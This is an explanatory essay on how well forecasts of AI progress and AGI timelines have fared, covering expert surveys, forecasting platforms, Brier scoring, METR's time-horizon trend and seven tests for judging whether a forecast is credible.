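In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI scientists when machines would reach 32 milestones, and in 2022 she asked a new, larger group the same questions. Scott Alexander graded both surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly* in June 2023. The table gives some of the median answers. Only the last entry for theorems is later than his essay.

| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | First done |
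|---|---|---|---|
| Win at the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |
| Beat the best people at the game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |

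The 2016 group's forecasts looked excellent at first. Six milestones had come earlier than its median forecast and six later, about the even split that good median forecasts should produce. The 2022 group did badly, with nine milestones coming earlier than it expected and none later. It gave future dates for things machines had already done, such as winning at poker. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that the experts had put four to ten years away.

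Alexander suspects that many experts hadn't thought much about the questions and chose timelines that sounded reasonable, a few years for an easy task and about fifty for a hard one, whatever the current date. Those timelines happened to fit in 2016, but by 2022 many of the same tasks were only months away. If he is right, the good result in 2016 was partly luck and isn't evidence of foresight.

Even after ChatGPT's release, experts underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. According to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty. AI solved one in 2026, about 28 years earlier than that. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

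Prizes and practice don't seem to improve AI forecasts much. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI progress from Metaculus, with prizes for the best forecasters. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Javier Prieto (2023) examined the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. On about 70% of them, the site's combined forecasts did better than giving every possible answer equal probability. But their average score was 0.7, compared with 2.2 for similar questions on other subjects (higher is better). Forecasts about two years ahead did no worse than those less than a year ahead.

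Overall, the tournament forecasts were neither too fast nor too slow, but only because forecasters underestimated scores on tests of AI while overestimating growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto warns against drawing strong conclusions from the overestimates, because some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that scientists mostly use for simulations, and the number of papers published in six months depends on the timing of conference deadlines.

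More recent forecasts have been too high in some cases and too low in others. Participants in the survey discussed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the best model got 81%. They also expected about half the revenue that AI companies actually earned. Todd, who was more bullish than most of the panel he joined in August 2025, predicted a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Models had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and they reached 94% by September 2026.

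Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, AI researchers did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This conclusion suits him because people had accused him of falling for hype, but he also lists his own mistakes. His ranking depends mostly on test scores and revenue, which rose quickly. Most of the same forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic growth or employment by now.

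### What was still slow in late 2026

Enthusiasts' forecasts about the economy have been the furthest ahead of events. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told *MIT Technology Review* that predictions about the models had been good but that the promised productivity gains hadn't appeared. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that institutions change slowly. The gains could also be just a few years late, since many companies had only just begun to use AI agents.

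One reason for the delay is that the models are still unreliable. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. The best five answered at least 96% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question. Most of the mistakes involved understanding pictures. Even small error rates matter in long jobs, because an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes will finish a hundred-step job without an error only about 37% of the time.

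Results on freelance work are similar. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real paid projects, Claude Fable 5.2's work was at least as good as a human professional's 41.3% of the time. The best agent managed 2.5% when the test came out thirteen months earlier. This is a large improvement, but a client would still have to reject more than half of the work.

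Automation of physical work has lagged too. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to fold laundry 45 years before proving publishable theorems, but the theorems may well have come first. This is partly because models can learn mathematics from a vast supply of text and check their own answers, while robots have to practise with real objects that slip and tear. Even Lifland and colleagues' November forecast covered only white-collar work.

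## How can a credible forecast be told from hype?

Most old forecasts of AI were worded too loosely to score fairly, and long-range forecasts on other subjects are little better. Muehlhauser, who traced the early AI forecasts to their sources, also looked for evidence on how well people predict anything ten or more years ahead. He learned very little, and Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* explains why. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check (there were about 6.1 billion). A 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 is hard to check because it doesn't specify how accurate they had to be. Another 1964 forecast, of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, is also hard to check because it's unclear whether Deep Blue, or anything else built by then, counts.

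Even the clear forecasts rarely came with a probability. If half of someone's forecasts come true, that is a good result if they were 50% sure of each one, but a poor result if they were 90% sure. It was also hard to judge how difficult the forecasts had been, because hardly anyone had asked ordinary educated people the same questions or worked out what a simple trend line would have predicted. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in the best-known studies ever checked the results, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful.

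The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he asked experts questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, shrink or stay the same, and compared their results with random guessing. The questions looked one to 25 years ahead, but by 2005 he could report results only for forecasts one or two years ahead and for longer ones, mostly three to five years ahead. People often cite his finding that accuracy fell towards chance by the fifth year as proof that long-range forecasting is hopeless, but Open Philanthropy notes that the decline was smaller than this suggests.

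Most questions in Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, which made superforecasters famous, were about events one to six months away. A superforecaster's excellent record is therefore much better evidence for their forecast of next spring's election than for their forecast of AGI in 2040. In 2023 Tetlock and his colleagues published results for forecasts up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than other forecasters at judging which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at judging which borders would change. Unlike AGI, both subjects change slowly and have a long history to learn from.

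### Scoring a probability

The usual way to score a forecast that comes with a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the formula is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. One who says 50% scores 0.25 either way, so anybody whose average is worse than 0.25 would have done better by giving even odds on everything.

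Because the Brier score squares the error, exaggerating your confidence makes your expected score worse. Suppose you correctly think an event has a 70% chance. If you say 70%, your expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, where lower is better. If you say 90% to sound more impressive, it rises to 0.25, and if you claim to be certain, it rises to 0.30.

We can learn little about a forecaster from a single score. Shane Legg's 65% chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 will score 0.12 if it arrives in time and 0.42 if it doesn't. A sceptic who gave it 5% would score 0.90 if it arrives and almost zero if it doesn't. One of them will look much wiser in January 2028 because of one event. Scores are also misleading when people answer different questions, because someone who forecasts the weather has far more data than someone who forecasts rare disasters. The fairest comparison is between people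 who answered the same questions over many years, but hardly anyone has such a record on AGI.

### Asking experts

Surveying people who work on AI is the simplest way to forecast AGI, but the result depends on who replies. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey, run in 2012 and 2013, whose combined medians Bostrom used in *Superintelligence*. Of about 550 people invited, 170 replied. The response rate was 65% among people who had attended conferences on AGI and 10% among members of the Greek professional association for AI, so the conference attendees supplied more than 40% of the replies. Their median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2040, the same as the whole survey's. The median was 2050 among the 29 people who replied from a list of the hundred most cited AI researchers.

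The definition matters at least as much. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could do "most human professions" as well as a typical person, and later thought they should have defined "most". Muehlhauser offered a more exact definition in 2016. The machine must do 95% of the occupations on the US government's list as well as the median paid worker, with at most six months of training and at most 10,000 times the worker's cost. Each of those numbers affects the forecast date. For example, a machine that did an accountant's work at 10,000 times the cost would interest scientists, but employers wouldn't replace accountants with it.

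Small changes in the wording of a survey question can move forecasts by decades. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the date for even odds that machines could outperform humans was almost seventy years later when the question was about "occupations" instead of "tasks". An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The gap suggests that many of the researchers had no settled opinion.

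People with no settled opinion may pick a number that sounds sensible. Muehlhauser suspects that anything under ten years seems rash to them when nobody can see a clear path to the technology, and that anything over fifty seems overconfident in the other direction. He noticed on a chart of published forecasts up to 2016 that the median date had moved about one year later for every year that passed.

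### Platforms and panels

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and standing panels such as the Forecasting Research Institute's ask people the same questions repeatedly and combine the answers. They also score forecasts on questions that resolve soon, so the organisers learn whom to trust. That advantage mostly disappears for a question about 2040, because nobody gets feedback for years. People who care about their score will spend their time on questions that resolve sooner. Participants on a public platform can also see the current forecast before they make their own, so a thousand forecasts may reflect only a few independent opinions.

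Questions on a forecasting platform need answers that a stranger could check, and AGI isn't easy to check. Organisers therefore often use a set of tests instead, but a machine might pass all of them without being what most people mean by AGI. Even an excellent forecast can therefore be about something other than what readers care about.

### Models based on computing power

Kurzweil and Moravec estimated when computers would match the brain's computing power. Muehlhauser gave this method very little weight, partly because estimates of that power differ by many orders of magnitude. He also quoted the objection that computers have probably had the computing power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while, yet nobody can build a tiny robot that finds its own energy and builds a home with others like it. Forecasters add some years for developing the software, but every allowance he had seen was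 based on intuition. The method's results agree fairly well with expert surveys, but the experts had probably read Moravec and Kurzweil.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model used a range of estimates of how much computing it might take to train a system that would transform the economy. It gave an even chance of such a system by about 2050, and two years later she moved her own estimate of that date to about 2040. The AI Futures Project's model adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

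In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues compared that model with simpler calculations of when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending the trend in staff reports of how much AI was helping them gave mid-2028. The full model, using only the runs in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold, gave February 2027.

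The results are close together, but they aren't independent, because most rely on evidence about a single company. The 1.7 figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of what it redacted had several plausible interpretations. If METR misread that evidence, several of the calculations would change together.

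### Extending a trend

Extending a trend requires no theory of how intelligence works. A large review of old technology forecasts, which Muehlhauser cites, found that people who extended measured trends were usually more accurate than experts who relied on judgment. But this method only works if the trend continues and measures what we want to know about.

The most widely used trend in AI is METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR first estimates how long skilled people take to do each of a set of software tasks. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The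 agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a task takes people, and agents usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so an agent's chance at any one of them may be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. When METR tested it on tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third of them, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

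Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on 20 November that the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Forecasters often ask when AI will manage a month of work. A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month, so the calculation is

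months to go = 3.6 × log₂(167 ÷ 27) = 3.6 × 2.63 ≈ 9.5

which gives a date of early September 2027.

That date assumes that 27 hours is right, but METR often has to guess how long a person would need for the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its previous set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says that most of the human times in the new set are estimates too. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the earlier data and finds that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly change the doubling time.

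The date also assumes that horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months. In January, METR put the doubling time at 196 days when measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The table shows how many months it would take at each rate to reach a horizon of one working month, starting from 27 hours or from a figure 2.3 times lower or higher.

| Doubling time | From 12 hours | From 27 hours | From 62 hours |
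|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11.2 | 7.7 | 4.2 |
| 3.6 months | 13.8 | 9.5 | 5.1 |
| 131 days | 16.5 | 11.3 | 6.1 |
| 196 days | 24.7 | 16.9 | 9.2 |

The answers range from four months to two years. The slowest rate is based partly on years when progress was clearly slower than it is now, so the bottom row is probably too pessimistic.

A constant doubling time also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling, so the assumption is reasonable for longer tasks, but nobody has enough data on month-long tasks to be sure it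 holds for them.

A 50% success rate would also be a poor standard for most jobs. In the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) noted that GPT-5's horizon was two hours and 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. If the same ratio holds now, the 27-hour horizon would shrink to about five hours at 80% success, and a horizon of a working month would arrive nine months later than at 50%, in the late spring of 2028.

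### Why a month of software work isn't AGI

METR warns against reading its chart as a forecast of when AI will do everybody's job. The tasks behind the chart come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR also compares the agents with people new to the project. Most jobs involve other people, unstated aims and knowledge built up over years.

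Even among programming tasks, the choice of tasks greatly affects a model's measured time horizon. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 38 hours on *WeirdML*, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, according to *WeirdML Time Horizons*. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the same model had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours.

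AI is also weaker at work that can't be graded automatically, such as choosing a research project. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on several measures of programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on other kinds of task. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's designs "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

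Tests on real work gave similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and found it much better than an earlier model at tasks with checkable answers, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

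The sharpest criticism comes from the author and investor Ramez Naam, whose *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI. Faisal writes that Naam found horizons at 80% success of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. If the horizon on real work starts at 16 minutes and doubles every 3.6 months, it will take nearly three years to reach a working month, and Naam argues that it is growing more slowly than that.

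Naam's figures don't simply correct METR's, because part of the shortfall may come from the requests. Employees sometimes ask for impossible things or leave out information that a colleague would know to ask for. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, and its models may do better. But for forecasting when AI will replace researchers, the work researchers hand over matters more than tasks that METR chose because a computer could mark them.

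People still treat the chart as a countdown. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who use it to argue that AGI is close, worriers who use it to argue that disaster is, and executives who have changed their strategy because of it. The journalist Derek Thompson argues that a chart shared this widely tends to lose its exact meaning.

### What the methods say now

The table compares recent estimates. Legg's is a personal judgment, and the date for the METR trend comes from the calculation above.

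| Method | What it forecasts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | Even odds by 2047 |
| Same survey | Machines able to do every occupation | Even odds by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, spring 2026 | 80% success at eight-hour software tasks | 2028 (superforecasters), 2030 (experts) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers better than the best human team | 2027 |
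| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI able to do all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| METR's trend, November 2026 | 50% success at month-long software tasks | About September 2027 |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |

Most of these estimates predict different events, so they disagree less than their ninety-year spread suggests. For example, AI could complete month-long software tasks in 2027 while nurses and plumbers keep their jobs for decades.

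The METR trend implies an earlier date than the panel's forecasts. If the 80% horizon is now about five hours, the trend would bring it to eight in two or three months, which is less than one doubling. That would be early 2027, a year before the superforecasters' median and three years before the experts'. The five-hour figure is only a rough estimate, and the panel answered in April and May, before the latest models came out. It will soon be clear whether the panel or the trend was more accurate.

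### Seven tests

There is no official standard for a credible AGI forecast. Commentators use tests from several sources, and seven of these tests come up often.

Tetlock and Muehlhauser insist that a forecast give a probability for a definite outcome, with resolution criteria that two strangers would apply in the same way. A forecast without these can't be scored.

A third test is whether the forecaster states the model behind the forecast. This test draws heavily on work by Stuart Armstrong, who organised the scoring of Kurzweil's predictions, and Kaj Sotala. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), they examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years away. They sorted the predictions by their basis, such as a causal model, a trend or expert judgment alone, and asked forecasters to spell out their assumptions so that others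 could challenge them.

Armstrong and Sotala also drew on research by the psychologist James Shanteau, which found that experts do well when a problem recurs, can be split into parts and gives quick feedback. Livestock judges and weather forecasters have these advantages, but AGI forecasters have almost none of them. Near-term checkpoints, the fourth test, supply some of the missing feedback. In August 2025, a reader pointed out that a curve published with *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at about four hours by the end of that year, while GPT-5 had just reached 25 minutes. Within five months of the forecast's publication, the reader could see that progress was behind it.

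Tetlock's best forecasters publicly revised their estimates often, usually by small amounts. Armstrong and Sotala also had to revise their claim that experts' predictions looked just like everybody else's. They accepted the correction after the research group AI Impacts found a spreadsheet error behind the comparison.

Tetlock values a forecaster's track record, and Rodney Brooks lets readers check his by dating his predictions and scoring them every year. The seventh test is whether forecasters disclose their interests, as is normal in medicine and finance. Critics of the AI industry such as Hanna and Bender insist on this most strongly, though the test applies to critics too.

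| Test | Simon: computer chess champion by 1967 | Kurzweil: 2029 | *AI 2027* | Citrini memo | "Not in our lifetime" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definite outcome and date | Yes | Yes for his bet, loosely for AGI | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Probability | No | Only what an even-money bet implies | Yes, but outside the story | No | No |
| Stated model | No | For hardware, not software | Yes, with a lot of judgment added | Causes, but few calculations | No |
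| Near-term checkpoints | No | Yes, for 2009 and 2019 | Yes, from mid-2025 | A few, within the story | No |
| Public revision | None known before 1967 | Same date since 1999 | Several times, in both directions | None | Nothing to revise |
| Track record | None yet | Marked, with mixed results | Marked, mostly good so far | Not given | Depends who says it |
| Disclosed interests | Yes, he built such programs | Yes, he sells books about it | Yes, the group wants a slowdown | Partly, it sells research to investors | Rarely |

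Simon's prediction fails most of the tests, but unlike many modern predictions, it was so clear that nobody could deny it had failed. If he had attached a probability of 90%, his Brier score would have been 0.81, and readers in 1967 would have known how much to discount his next prediction.

The Citrini memo shows how precise numbers can mislead. Its unemployment rate of 10.2% in June 2028 is part of a scenario with no stated probability, though it looks like the most checkable claim in the table. An actual rate of 4% that month would not contradict any forecast in the memo.

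"Not in our lifetime" is the weakest of the five, although it sounds cautious. It defines neither the event nor the lifetime, so a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old could both agree with it while expecting AGI forty years apart. Minsky used nearly the same words in 1961 to predict that machines would surpass us. A sceptic could easily do better, for instance by giving a 10% chance that machines will meet Muehlhauser's 95% definition by 2045 and predicting that no model will satisfy Epoch AI's employee standard before 2029. That forecast could be proved wrong within three years, which is a good reason to take it seriously.

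Muehlhauser himself made such a claim in 2016, confidently predicting that human-level AI wouldn't arrive within ten years. He was right by his own demanding definition.

### Passing the tests and being wrong

A forecast can pass all seven tests and still be wrong. The AI Futures Project publishes its model, its probabilities and its mistakes, yet in August 2026 it put the chance of the speed-up that METR's evidence implied three months later below 4%. If METR is right, that forecast's Brier score is at least 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1. Someone with good instincts and no model might have guessed correctly.

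We can use these tests to judge whether a forecast can be checked and whether the forecaster would learn anything from being wrong, but not whether the forecast is true. The AI Futures Project had written down a number, so when its forecast missed, Lifland and colleagues could search the model for the faulty part.

A forecaster can also state a model without relying on it. Muehlhauser noticed that when he talked people out of one piece of their reasoning about AI, their predicted date rarely changed. He suspected that the reasoning had never produced the date, and thought the same might be true of his own forecast. Readers can check for this by seeing whether the date changes when an input does. Kurzweil's date, for example, stayed at 2029 when he lowered his estimate of the brain's computing speed.

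### When is a new date an honest one?

Forecasters can honestly push back their date for AGI every year, although doing so looks evasive and sometimes is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance of AGI each year for as long as it hasn't arrived. Their median date is then about 13 and a half years away. If a year passes without AGI and nothing else changes, the median is still 13 and a half years away, so the date has moved back by a year even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind.

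The odds of AGI by a fixed date, however, such as Legg's odds for 2028, should fall as the years pass without AGI. A forecaster whose odds stay the same must have learned something that makes AGI look closer, and should be able to say what it was.

Honest revisions also go in both directions. A forecaster who thinks they will probably move to a later date next year should adopt that date now. Kokotajlo's median moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, as we would expect from someone responding to evidence. The size of the last change is less reassuring. In August he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November the whole team expected one in 2027, mainly because of a single report. Either he was too confident in August or the team is giving the report too much weight.

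Cotra's revision shows that a well-explained change can still turn out to be a mistake. In January 2026 she guessed that the best time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range from 15 to 40. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she called that guess much too conservative and suggested more than 100 hours. METR's figure in November was 27 hours. It is much closer to her first guess, but the comparison is inconclusive because METR used a harder set of tasks. We can see this only because she left the old numbers in place and explained the new ones.

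Evasion is harder to notice when a forecaster keeps the date but changes the definition of AGI. Legg has been open about applying his 2028 date to the less demanding Minimal AGI, so readers can take this into account. A promoter who switched to an easier definition without saying so could claim that the original forecast was right.
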